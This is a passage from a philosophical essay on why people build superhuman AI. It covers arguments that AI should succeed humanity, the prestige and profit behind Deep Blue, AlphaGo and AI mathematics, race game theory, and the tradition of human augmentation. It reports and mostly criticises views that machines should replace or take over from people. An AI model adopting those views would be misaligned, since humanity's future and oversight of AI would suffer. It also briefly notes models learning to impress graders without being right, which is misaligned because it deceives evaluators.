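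The best-known supporter today is probably Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. He gave a four-step argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025):

1. No government or organisation can act for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
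3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that AI, or people enhanced by AI, will inevitably succeed us. His fourth step, that the most intelligent beings eventually gain the most power, is doubtful even among humans, since the cleverest scientists rarely run governments. Even if all four steps are true, they show only that machines will take over, not that this would be good, just as the inevitability of death does not make death good.

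Sutton has a separate reason for welcoming the change. From "the point of view of the universe", he says, dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and living things are now designing minds. We can have children without understanding how intelligence works, but he thinks we will understand the minds we design. Today's AI is a poor example of this because its builders train large networks and then struggle to understand what they have made. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he recommends that people embrace the next step with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

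Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organises events and interviews about what he calls a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. At a symposium he held in New York, which Samuel describes in *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it, and asked whether we should let AI carry it further if it can. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026), who used to share Faggella's view, takes him to mean that people have a duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium, but this does not show that they agreed with him, since a former congressman who also attended told the room that he wanted AI to remain a tool.

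In *The Silicon Man*, a March 2026 essay, Ginevra Davis suggested that making our successors might be humanity's purpose. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes her as saying that "man evolved to mine the silicon". On 5 October Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. The philosopher Émile Torres reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) that several critics took Musk to mean that machines should replace people. In an interview released on 1 December and translated into Chinese in 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), Musk said that people might be a bootloader but that he was still on humanity's side, and he hoped that superintelligent machines would look after us. He can hold both positions, because machines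 could spread to the stars without removing anyone from the Earth.

Most public arguments about AI and extinction assume that extinction would be terrible. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compared the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast and found that optimists and pessimists about extinction differed mainly in their forecasts and in their beliefs about what causes what. Better evidence could in principle narrow those differences, but it would not settle a dispute with someone who thinks our extinction would be acceptable if something better took our place.

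### Two arguments

Supporters usually mix two arguments. Faggella, for instance, speaks of both bliss and new forms of moral value. The first argument is about welfare, meaning how well a life goes for the one who lives it:

1. Welfare has final value, whoever has it.
2. Machines could be conscious and could therefore have welfare.
3. Some machines could have far more welfare than any person.
4. Creating a being with a very good life makes the world better.
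5. It would therefore be good to create such machines.

The second is about excellence:

1. Understanding, creativity and other powers of the intellect have final value, whether or not anyone enjoys them.
2. A mind with much more of them is a higher form of existence.
3. Machines could have far more of them than any person.
4. It would therefore be good to create such machines.

*When Mass Suicide Might be Morally Right* (Torres, 2014) sets out the welfare argument in detail, though Torres now opposes the successor view. The essay suggests that a superintelligence might be capable of happiness as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a guinea pig's. It builds on the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first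 war, because extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later. Torres reasoned that if the loss of those future people is so bad, failing to create far happier machines is a similar loss.

Many philosophers reject the fourth premise of the welfare argument. Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. If nobody builds the machine, there is no machine that is worse off as a result. But Narveson's position makes it hard to explain why the end of humanity would be bad apart from the harm to people alive at the time.

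The welfare argument alone gives no reason to build a machine that *outthinks* us. A dog asleep in the sun may well be happier than its owner doing the accounts. If happiness is the aim, builders might produce more of it with many simple, contented minds than with one brilliant mind. To connect welfare with intellect, supporters have to say that greater minds enjoy better kinds of happiness, which relies partly on the excellence argument.

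*Passing The Torch* (2025) applies the excellence argument to pure mathematics, cosmology and philosophy. It suggests that if advancing these subjects matters more than anything else, a world that AI dominates may be preferable to one in which humanity continues. The subjects need spare wealth and patient institutions, which human societies have rarely sustained for long, whereas machines could pursue them indefinitely. But very few people value pure mathematics above everything else, and those who do would still have to decide whether it is worth anything when nobody is aware of it.

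### Whether intelligence has value without consciousness

A superintelligence might have no experiences, and Bostrom's definition leaves open whether it is conscious. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he imagined a future full of economic and technological marvels with nobody to benefit from them, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. The welfare argument implies that such a future would be worthless.

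Some supporters accept this. Faggella's interview *Martin Rees* is subtitled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". Rees, a cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society, thinks losing our species would be a smaller tragedy than wasting the chance to start a far more diverse future.

A supporter of the excellence argument could deny that consciousness matters. In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore asked readers to imagine a very beautiful world and a very ugly one that no one would ever see. He thought it would be better for the beautiful one to exist. A theorem that an unconscious machine proves in an empty universe might be good in the same way. But within a decade Moore had concluded that nothing seems to be good in itself unless it includes some feeling. Most people would probably agree with him, at least about the theorem.

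*In the infinite game there is no win condition* proposes that agency, the capacity to act on goals, is the source of value we would share with machines that feel nothing. But agency is very common. A chess program acts on the goal of winning, and by some broad definitions even a thermostat has a goal. Nobody thinks it cruel to beat the program, or to switch it off when it is about to win. Supporters could say that only sophisticated agency counts, but then they need to explain why adding more planning to something worthless makes it valuable.

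If consciousness does matter, people would have to detect it in machines before stepping aside, and scientists have no agreed test for it. A chatbot that has learned from human writing can describe joy convincingly whether or not it feels any. If people handed over the world to machines that felt nothing, there might be nobody left to notice the mistake.

### Whether more intelligence makes a mind better

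The excellence argument also assumes that we can rank minds from lower to higher. The forthcoming chapter *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* objects that intelligence has many dimensions. Bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees have very different abilities, suited to how each one lives, and it makes little sense to ask which is the most intelligent overall. A stronger ability can even be a disadvantage, since it may bring in more information than an animal has time to sort through, or use more energy.

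This is a good objection to a single scale, but supporters don't need one. If Ann is taller, stronger and faster than Bea, she is ahead physically, however much weight we give each trait. Similarly, a machine that beat us at every kind of thinking would be ahead of us whatever the weights. The objection matters more for a machine that is superb at mathematics but poor at understanding jokes, because its ranking depends on the weights. Real machines may well stay uneven, and even a superintelligence need only surpass us in *practically* every field.

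A mind can also think better than another without its existence being more valuable. We do not usually treat a Nobel Prize winner's life as worth more than the life of someone who struggled at school, though it seems we should if greater intellect made an existence more valuable.

Supporters can answer that most of us rank a human life above a mouse's, largely because of our mental abilities. If having much better minds puts us above mice, then machines with much better minds than ours should rank above us. Critics can reply that worth depends on passing a threshold. The political philosopher John Rawls compared moral equality to lying inside a circle, where some points are nearer the centre than others but all are equally inside. On this view, anyone who can care about their life and plan for it counts fully, and a superintelligence that did the same would be our equal.

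If all minds above some threshold of intellect have equal worth, the threshold has to go somewhere, and it is suspicious that humans put it just below themselves. But anyone who thinks worth rises with intellect has to explain why large differences in intellect between people make no difference to their worth.

### Whether intelligence is good for those who have it

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, questions whether general intelligence, the ability to deal flexibly with almost any problem, benefits even its possessors, judging mainly by survival. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without it, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. After an asteroid struck 66 million years ago and roughly three-quarters of species died out, the survivors tended to be small animals that could eat many things and shelter underground or in water. A trait can also help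 individual animals while endangering their species. Klotz cites research that birds with relatively large brains are less likely to die in a given period, but that large-brained mammals face a higher risk of extinction because they have long pregnancies and few young.

Klotz's central claim is that general intelligence is the only biological strategy that leads a species to threaten its own existence. He calls this the "existential risk paradox". People took about 290,000 years to develop farming and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. He expects the paradox to affect an artificial general intelligence too, even one with good goals, because the knowledge needed to cure a disease can also help to make one.

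The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair to people. Horseshoe crabs are a group of many species, most of them long extinct, while *Homo sapiens* is one species, and a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. We can learn little from the mass extinctions either, because no generally intelligent species was alive during them, as Klotz more or less concedes. Even the paradox may not be unique to intelligence. Klotz praises cyanobacteria for lasting some three billion years, but some geologists think the oxygen they released into the air set off an ice age severe enough to threaten the cyanobacteria themselves.

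He replies to five objections:

- Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, has argued that we should not make machines to which we would owe anything. Klotz agrees that this is a reason for caution, but points out that people may build them anyway.
- Designers might keep the benefits of intelligence and leave out the dangers. He answers that nobody knows how to separate them.
- Intelligence might prevent extinction, for example by deflecting an asteroid. He finds this the most compelling objection, but thinks people have so far created new dangers faster than they have learned to control them.
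- Evolution cannot tell us what we ought to do. He accepts this, and says he is only challenging a factual premise of the case for building such machines.
- Intelligence may be valuable whether or not it helps anyone survive. He partly accepts this, but asks whether understanding and beauty outweigh the danger.

The last objection matters most to the successor view, and its force depends on which argument a supporter uses. On the welfare argument, survival matters because a good life adds more welfare the longer it lasts. If machines enjoyed ten times our welfare each year but destroyed themselves after 1,000 years, while people would have lasted 100,000, the people would have had ten times as much welfare in total. On the excellence argument, a shorter existence can still be the better one, just as few of us think a tortoise's life was greater than Mozart's because Mozart died at 35.

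### Adding minds or replacing people

If the premises are all true and greater minds would be good in themselves, we have a reason to build them, but not yet a reason to replace people with them. Similarly, a city's reason to build an opera house is not in itself a reason to knock down the school. To justify replacing people, supporters need a further premise, such as that people and these machines cannot live together, or that we ought always to produce as much value as possible.

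Lack of room is a weak reason to replace people with machines. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so machines that could spread through the solar system would lose almost nothing by leaving the whole planet to us. Keeping people also ensures that the world still has conscious minds if the machines turn out not to be conscious.

A strict maximiser would disagree. If a machine could turn sunlight into more happiness than people can, leaving us even one two-billionth of that sunlight would be too much. Torres extended this reasoning in 2014, arguing that if a single superintelligence could feel more pleasure than all people together, and it enjoyed torturing them, a utilitarian who wanted the greatest total happiness would have to let it. Robert Nozick had described a similar "utility monster" in 1974, as an objection to utilitarianism. Both examples seem much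 better reasons to doubt that total happiness is all that counts than to make way for the monster.

Some people hold milder views. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, maintain that humanity has absolute value and that we should preserve it. But they suggest that an artificial successor might carry on that value if disease or a ruined climate were about to drive us extinct. Others want people to become the successors, as Moravec's surgical patients would. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that many who reject rule by separate machines still want transformed humans to take over from biological ones. Whether that counts as survival depends partly on whether a computer copy of someone's mind would be that person or only resemble them.

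Teslo also separates the wish for extinction from "handover", in which people survive but let AI direct their future. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for handing over most high-stakes decisions once the AIs are well tested. Someone can support this without believing that machines matter more than people, just as a patient can trust a surgeon's judgement without thinking the surgeon's life is worth more.

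### Williams and the human prejudice

Many people would object to all this simply because they are human and want humanity to continue. Samuel recounts that in 2015 Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of "speciesism" when Musk disagreed that digital minds should take over. The philosopher Peter Singer made the word famous in the 1970s, using it for a bias towards one's own species, which he compared to racism.

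The philosopher Bernard Williams answered the charge in "The Human Prejudice", published posthumously in 2006. Anyone who tells us to adopt the point of view of the universe, as Sutton does, assumes that the universe has one, and Williams thought it didn't. In his view, things are important *to* somebody, and human beings are important to human beings. People who say so aren't claiming a special place in the cosmos, and lacking one is no reason for them to care less about each other.

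Williams also thought the comparison with racism failed. Racists usually feel that they need a reason beyond race, so they falsely claim that the people they despise are stupid or dangerous. But if someone asks why you pulled a stranger out of a river, "he's a human being" is a good enough answer. Williams also imagined benevolent and fair-minded aliens who know far more than we do and conclude that the world would be better without us. He wrote that the question at that point is "Which side are you on?", and he did not think we would have to prove the aliens wrong before resisting them.

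Supporters of the successor view can reply that nationalists ask the same question in unjust wars. White South Africans who opposed apartheid heard it from their neighbours, and they were right to ignore it. A reader commenting on *Alignment and succession* argues that people who refuse to say what makes anything valuable are relying on might, which machines may soon have more of, while people who do say may find that a machine has more of whatever they name. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argues that it would be unethical to keep powerful AI systems as slaves.

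These replies work well against anyone who would ignore the interests of machines altogether. If a machine can suffer, the fact that it is made of silicon is no better an excuse for hurting it than skin colour is for hurting a person. Williams could agree, since he thought people should care about the suffering of animals. But it does not follow that we should let machines replace us. A family that refuses to give up its home to a more talented family is not prejudiced. Historically, racists claimed that superior peoples could displace inferior ones, so the analogy with racism counts against replacement at least as much as against Williams.

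The dilemma also has an answer, which rests on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's distinction between valuing a particular thing and wanting as much as possible of the qualities that make it valuable. Parents may love their daughter for her wit and kindness, but they would not exchange her for a wittier and kinder child. Similarly, people can say what is good about humanity without agreeing that anything with more of those qualities may replace humanity.

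Even an impartial judge would condemn killing people to make room for machines, so the case against it does not depend on partiality toward humans. Williams's argument matters more if nobody is killed. Suppose people freely and gradually stopped having children and left a flourishing world to machines. Nobody's rights would have been violated, and any objection would have to come largely from attachment to humanity itself. Williams shows that people can have that attachment without justifying it from an impartial point of view, but not that someone who lacks it is mistaken.

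People have nothing like that free choice yet. Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people". Torres argues that almost none of the 8.3 billion people alive want AI to take over. If that is even roughly right, a succession in the near future would fail Sutton's own condition, however excellent the successors were.

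## Prestige, profit and rivalry as motives

A company can build a greater mind just to gain fame, money or a lead over a competitor. It doesn't have to believe that such a mind is worth having, as supporters of the successor view do. These motives are also easier to observe than curiosity or concern for the sick, because they affect prize funds, share prices and launch dates.

### Beating the champion

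In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in New York. IBM spent about $5 million to stage it, according to Business Standard. Schaeffer and Plaat report in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that IBM valued the free publicity at $500 million and that its share price rose by more than $10 to a new high. That valuation is a hundred times what the event cost, though developing the machine must have cost a good deal more. Even when Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue in 1996, IBM valued the publicity at more than $250 million.

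A match against a champion persuades people partly because it is a good measurement. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* recommends games as tests because they give a "clear, unambiguous signal of success" and get harder as the opponent improves. Many other tests are less clear. A model may answer an exam question correctly only because it read the answer during training, and people who rate chatbots disagree about what a good answer is. A champion has also beaten the other leading players, so a machine that wins one match seems better than all of them. The match is also a good advertisement because people who can't follow the moves can still understand the score.

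The score of the six-game match barely shows that Deep Blue was the better player, though. Deep Blue won two games, Kasparov won one, and they drew three. If two players are equally strong, each has an even chance of winning at least two out of three games that are not drawn. Schaeffer and Plaat thought that Kasparov had played the better chess and wasted his chances. He resigned the second game in a position he could have drawn, and he lost the last after blundering on his seventh move. They also noted that IBM had bought its place in the match, whereas a human challenger has to qualify by beating other leading grandmasters.

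Kasparov asked for a ten-game rematch, but IBM retired Deep Blue to the Smithsonian. Stopping after a win was good advertising, although more games would have given a better measure of the machine's strength. IBM may also have stopped because its team had reached its goal. IBM's company history, *Deep Blue*, stresses that the same technology later helped with drug discovery and financial modelling. But those uses needed fast computers that do many calculations at once, which IBM could have built without playing chess.

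DeepMind, which Google owned, had a better scientific reason for its own contest. In March 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in Seoul. An equally strong player would do at least that well about 19 per cent of the time, but AlphaGo's later wins over other leading players, including Ke Jie, then the best in the world, left little doubt that it was stronger than Lee. AlphaGo had learned from human games and then from hundreds of thousands of games against itself, and Google said it hoped to use the same general methods on other problems. IBM, by contrast, had hired a grandmaster to work full-time on Deep Blue's knowledge of chess, which could not be used for anything else.

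DeepMind's later work fulfilled much of that hope. AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero taught itself Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems, the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design. He also writes that more than 200 million people watched the 2016 match. Google made a smaller claim that year, reporting that tens of millions of people in China watched live and that a hashtag about the match drew 200 million page views.

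The Go defeats may also have influenced governments. In July 2017 China's cabinet published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Quartz relays a *New York Times* report in which two unnamed professors who had advised the government said the defeats had played a role. If they were right, a match that made Google famous in China also helped to create a rival to it there. But two anonymous advisers are thin evidence of a government's motives, and a plan that ranged from court documents to Arctic exploration surely had other causes. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations compared the Lee match to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that frightened the United States into the space race, and urged Americans to respond with a surge of their own.

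### Why AI companies train on mathematics

A Go program can learn from playing itself because every game ends in a win or a loss. A model can learn mathematics in a similar way. It receives a statement and writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer checks every step. Training makes the model more likely to repeat the kind of reasoning that led to a valid proof and less likely to repeat the kind that led to a failed one. Because nobody has to read the proofs, the model can make millions of attempts. To train a model on legal essays in the same way, a company would have to pay lawyers to mark them, and the model might learn to write essays that impress lawyers without being right.

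The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), a statement of the values mathematicians want to protect, calls this "an effectively unlimited source of feedback". But this feedback has limits. If someone translates a problem into Lean wrongly, the model may prove a different statement from the one people cared about, and the checker will accept it. A model also learns nothing more from problems it can already solve every time, so developers need a steady supply of harder ones.

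Few companies would spend so much on theorems if the skill had no other use. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and most mathematicians believed that a kind of square grid was close to the best arrangement. The model found arrangements that give many more such pairs when *n* is large. OpenAI (2026) argued that a model able to keep a long argument coherent would also be useful in biology, engineering and medicine, and "most importantly AI research itself". Using AI for AI research is Good's loop, in which machines design better machines.

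People disagree about whether skill at mathematics carries over to other subjects. Alper and colleagues call this transfer an assumption, but Jim Portegies, who convened the group that wrote the declaration, told a Dutch newspaper that AI's general reasoning does improve as it gets better at mathematics. The Erdős result cannot settle the question because it came from a general-purpose model. It shows that general training can produce good mathematics, but the companies need skill at mathematics to carry over to other subjects.

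A fairer test is to train a model on mathematics alone and see whether it improves at anything else. Huan and colleagues tried this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). When they rewarded a model for correct answers, its gains carried over well to other subjects, but when they trained it to imitate written solutions, it often got worse at those subjects. That is encouraging for the companies, since training with a proof checker also rewards success. However, the model was small by current standards, and curing a disease takes far more than doing better on reasoning tests.

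### Theorems and investors

Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University who helped write the Leiden declaration, suspects a simpler motive. In June 2026 he said the main laboratories were in "a competition to the death" and were using mathematics to attract investment in order to survive (The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*). At the time, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, were preparing to sell shares, and people expected OpenAI to follow.

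Harris developed the charge in *"there's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics*, a post on his blog, Silicon Reckoner. He wrote that this force would keep shaking mathematics as long as doing so could build market valuation, citing SpaceX, whose value had just risen by 19 per cent in a day. The example is weak because SpaceX also launches rockets and satellites, and nobody has shown that its investors cared about theorems. Harris is right that the companies had a motive and that the timing suited them, but that does not show how much money the mathematics brought in.

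OpenAI gives a different account. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its announcement about the equations of fluid flow, says that a major goal is to "empower scientists". When OpenAI released hundreds of further results in October, it said it had to keep testing its unreleased models on mathematics to develop better tools for researchers, and it promised to pay for workshops where people could study the major results (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*).

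OpenAI's attempt on the Navier–Stokes problem is better evidence about motives than either side's general statements. The problem is one of seven that were each given a $1 million prize. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems and had a breakthrough on 15 August 2026. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of what followed. On 1 September, OpenAI heard rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. It set its agents to work on all the open ones, inspired by the rumours and by how much its newest model had improved, and four days later they had solved Navier–Stokes. OpenAI said that neither its staff nor its agents had seen the other team's work. It offered to wait for Buckmaster to publish, or to let him write a paper about its result,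 but it would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because he worked for a competitor.

The prize money is unlikely to explain this. Willison calculates that the agents' output across all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though he does not know what the unreleased model cost to run. Curiosity about fluids does not explain it very well either, because if OpenAI believed the rumours, it could have learned the answer by waiting. Willison thinks the company saw an opportunity to demonstrate the power of its latest model. A demonstration shows both the company and investors how good the model is, as Deep Blue's match did, so OpenAI and Harris may both be right about the motive.

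### If others will build it anyway

Amodei argues against stopping AI development because rivals would carry on. If a dangerous machine will be built whatever one company does, that company's restraint seems only to give someone else the lead. Klowden and Tao describe this kind of "prisoner's dilemma", in which competition has pushed organisations to adopt AI tools in a hurry, without asking why anyone should be developing them.

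Suppose two companies, A and B, must each either build a superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one builds, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both build, they race and take risks, and each gets 2. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by building whether B holds back (4 instead of 3) or builds (2 instead of 1). The same is true for B, so both build and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would have got if both had held back. Trust would not help, because a company that was certain its rival would hold back would build and get 4.

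Now suppose that a superintelligence is so dangerous, even to its owner, that building one alone is worth only 2.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| A builds | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

Company A now does better by holding back if company B holds back, but it still does better by building if B builds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Once both companies are holding back, neither has a reason to change, but each has to trust the other to keep holding back.

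The payoffs in the table determine how much the companies need to trust each other. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Holding back is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, to A, while building is worth 2 whatever B does. So A should hold back if *p* is more than one half. If being the only one to build were worth 2.5, A would have to be more than two-thirds sure that B would hold back. The companies need less trust if the machine is more dangerous to its builder, because building is then worth less.

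Danger could also lower the payoff when both companies build. If a race were so reckless that each got only 0.5 from it, and one machine were less dangerous to everybody than two, A would do better to hold back even if it knew that B was building. A company that believed this could hold back without trusting its rival to do the same, so "others will build it anyway" would be a poor reason to build.

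Companies can also escape the prisoner's dilemma if they play it repeatedly and each holds back until the other builds, then builds in every later round. A company that builds first gets 4 points instead of 3 in that round, but 2 instead of 3 in every round after it, so it gains nothing overall if it expects at least one more round. The prospect of retaliation might restrain companies that release a new model every few months. It would be less likely to restrain a company that expected its next machine to put it too far ahead for anyone to retaliate.

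Governments could change the payoffs by penalising companies that build. If the penalty were 2 points, a lone builder in the prisoner's dilemma would get 2 instead of 4, and two builders would get nothing each, so each company would do better by holding back, whatever the other did. But governments would have to find out who was building, and no higher authority could penalise the governments themselves. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no system of inspections, and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme.

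### Which table fits companies and governments

Observers can't easily tell from behaviour which game the players are in, because in both tables a player who expects the other to build will build too. OpenAI's response to the Navier–Stokes rumours fits either table, and so does China's 2017 plan, if the Go defeats prompted it. Calls for a joint slowdown also fit both, since every player in either table would rather that both held back than that both built.

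The tables differ only in what a player would do if it were confident that its rival was holding back, and no leading AI company has been in that position. The closest thing to a test was in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled a new model over safety fears, as Markianos and Choo (2026) reported in the newsletter Platformer. Its competitors had not stopped, so under both tables it would have gone ahead. Evidently a company can sometimes judge a model too risky to release even when it has rivals. But OpenAI stayed in the race, and just over a week later it published its new mathematical results and said it was working to release the model that had produced them.

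The evidence favours viewing companies' competition to release the next commercial model as a prisoner's dilemma. A company that releases a better model than its rivals gains customers and investors, while much of any harm falls on other people. The evidence also favours this view of governments, but it is much weaker because it consists mostly of what advisers and commentators have said about governments' motives.

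The evidence does not settle which table is right for superintelligence, because the answer depends on how dangerous the machine would be to its own builder, and nobody has built one. But anyone who thinks a superintelligence might well kill everyone, including its builders, should not value building it alone at 4. They are probably in a stag hunt, where mistrust is the obstacle to restraint. In that case, the possibility that others may build it is at least as much a reason to seek agreements that both sides can check as it is a reason to build.

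Klowden and Tao say that there is no practical way to "put the genie back in the bottle". The claim is reasonable for AI tools that hundreds of millions of people already use, but much less convincing for a superintelligence, which nobody has built.

### What these motives can justify

Prestige, more than the other motives for building such machines, depends on beating people. Deep Blue would not have been on the cover of *Newsweek* for playing well against another computer. The prestige also runs out, since nobody will now become famous by building a machine that beats the world chess champion. Anyone who wants that kind of fame has to find something that people still do best. The desire for prestige explains why companies seek out famous unsolved problems, but it does not justify doing so, because admiration may be a sign that an achievement is valuable, but people also admire things that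 are not.

Profit is a somewhat better justification. A customer who pays for a machine's work presumably expects to gain from it, and so does the seller. But the price doesn't reflect harm to people outside the sale, such as a worker who loses a job or a bystander whom the machine endangers. Profit also doesn't require a machine that outthinks people, since a cheap one that does ordinary office work could make its owner very rich.

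Rivalry can justify more than prestige or profit can. If a cruel government were about to build a machine that would let it rule everyone else, a better government might be right to build one first. Companies similarly argue that the most careful builder should be in the lead. That argument could be right for one of them, but each can claim to be the most careful. A leader may also draw new competitors into the race, as DeepMind perhaps did with AlphaGo.

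A justification based on rivalry also holds only while the rival is still competing. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the project to build the atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first. When he learned at the end of 1944 that the Germans had given up, he left, but most of his colleagues stayed.

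## The case for machines that extend human thought instead of rivalling it

Since the 1960s, some engineers have judged a machine by how much better people think when they use it, while companies that race each other judge it by whom it beats. A machine can meet the engineers' standard without outthinking anyone. Supporters of this aim, called augmentation, hope for many of the same cures and discoveries as the builders of superior minds, but they want people to keep doing part of the thinking.

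### Partners and clerks

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider based his case partly on a study of himself. He recorded his working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think. He once spent several hours putting the results of six experiments on speech into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see what they showed. He was embarrassed to find how often he had chosen what to attempt by how much clerical work it would take.

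He proposed that computers do this work. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while the computer searched, calculated, plotted graphs and tested models against data. He compared the partnership to that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which depend on each other.

If a computer had done all of Licklider's preparation instantly, the other 15 per cent of his work would still have taken as long as before, so he could have worked at most 6.7 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.15). A machine that did the whole job would not have this limit, which is why Amodei expects a tenfold speed-up in biology only from machines that do everything a biologist does. But Licklider also hoped computers would help people think better. He wanted people to work out what their questions were by trial and error, with a computer pointing out flaws as they went.

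Two years later the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, described what such work might look like. An architect at a screen designs a house on a steep hillside with the help of a computer, which Engelbart calls the architect's "clerk". The computer shows him the building from any angle and calculates that one window will reflect the sun onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it.

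Engelbart doubted that a lack of intelligence held people back. People think with the help of tools, language, methods and training, and he thought improving all of these could increase their effectiveness as much as modern transport had increased their mobility since the days of the horse. He argued that the extra intelligence would belong to the whole system of a trained person and their tools. He wanted to start with computer programmers, because they could use their new abilities to build better tools for the next round. His plan resembled the process Good described three years later, in which machines design better machines, except that Engelbart's included people.

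Engelbart's idea that intelligence belongs to the whole system of person and tool has a problem. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, point out that a calculator arguably gives us the right answer without making us better at mathematics, because it does the mathematics for us. Engelbart could reply that a person with a calculator is a better system than a person without one. But by that reasoning, someone who forwarded every question to a superintelligence and read out the replies would also be part of a highly intelligent system. If augmentation is to differ from replacement, the person has to do some of the thinking that matters, such as choosing the problem or understanding the answer.

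Designers can build machines to extend human thought. Erler and Müller describe two proposals for an AI that gives moral advice. One would work out what your own values imply and suggest the best course of action. The other would question you as Socrates did, so that you had to think the matter through yourself.

### Weizenbaum and the tasks computers ought not to do

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a simple chatbot called ELIZA that could imitate a psychotherapist by turning what people typed into questions. Berry (2023) recounts in *The Limits of Computation* that Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum argued that we ought not to give computers certain tasks, such as the decisions of judges and psychiatrists,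 even if they can do them. A computer might sometimes decide correctly, he wrote, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

The computer scientist Bruce Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, summarised the argument in three steps:

1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because language cannot describe everything in human experience.
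3. It is therefore wrong to give computers tasks that call for understanding of, and empathy for, those problems.

This argument doesn't depend on computers being stupid. McCarthy accused Weizenbaum of saying that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) quoted his own book, where he had written that he saw no way to put a limit on a computer's intelligence. But he thought its intelligence would always be alien to ours in some human affairs, because a computer could not grow up as a person does. McCarthy saw nothing wrong with machine psychotherapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy "cures" some disorders too, and that a machine's patients would learn to see themselves as mere objects.

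Buchanan objected that it is sometimes right to treat people as anonymous, for example when they vote. He also warned that the argument, if pushed to extremes, implies that the worst human decision-maker is better than the best program. Innocent defendants might well prefer a program that would free them to a tired judge who would send them to prison. Weizenbaum gave a partial answer in a 1972 article, which Berry quotes. If no human being is responsible for a machine's output, he wrote, nobody has any basis for challenging it. That is a good reason to make judges explain and answer for every verdict, but they could still take a program's advice.

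Weizenbaum's main argument does not apply to most purely intellectual tasks. Having a machine prove a theorem about prime numbers treats nobody as less than a whole person, and the proof requires no empathy. People can also accept the basis for the result, since each step of a valid proof, like a winning move in chess, is equally good whoever or whatever produced it.

Philosophy is a harder case. A machine could write an argument about how people should live, and readers could judge it as they would a stranger's. But if they adopted the conclusion only because the machine had reached it, they would be giving up the choice. Weizenbaum distinguished choosing from deciding, which a calculation can do, and wrote that "power is nothing if it is not the power to choose". Mathematics involves choice too, since somebody has to pick which theorems are worth proving.

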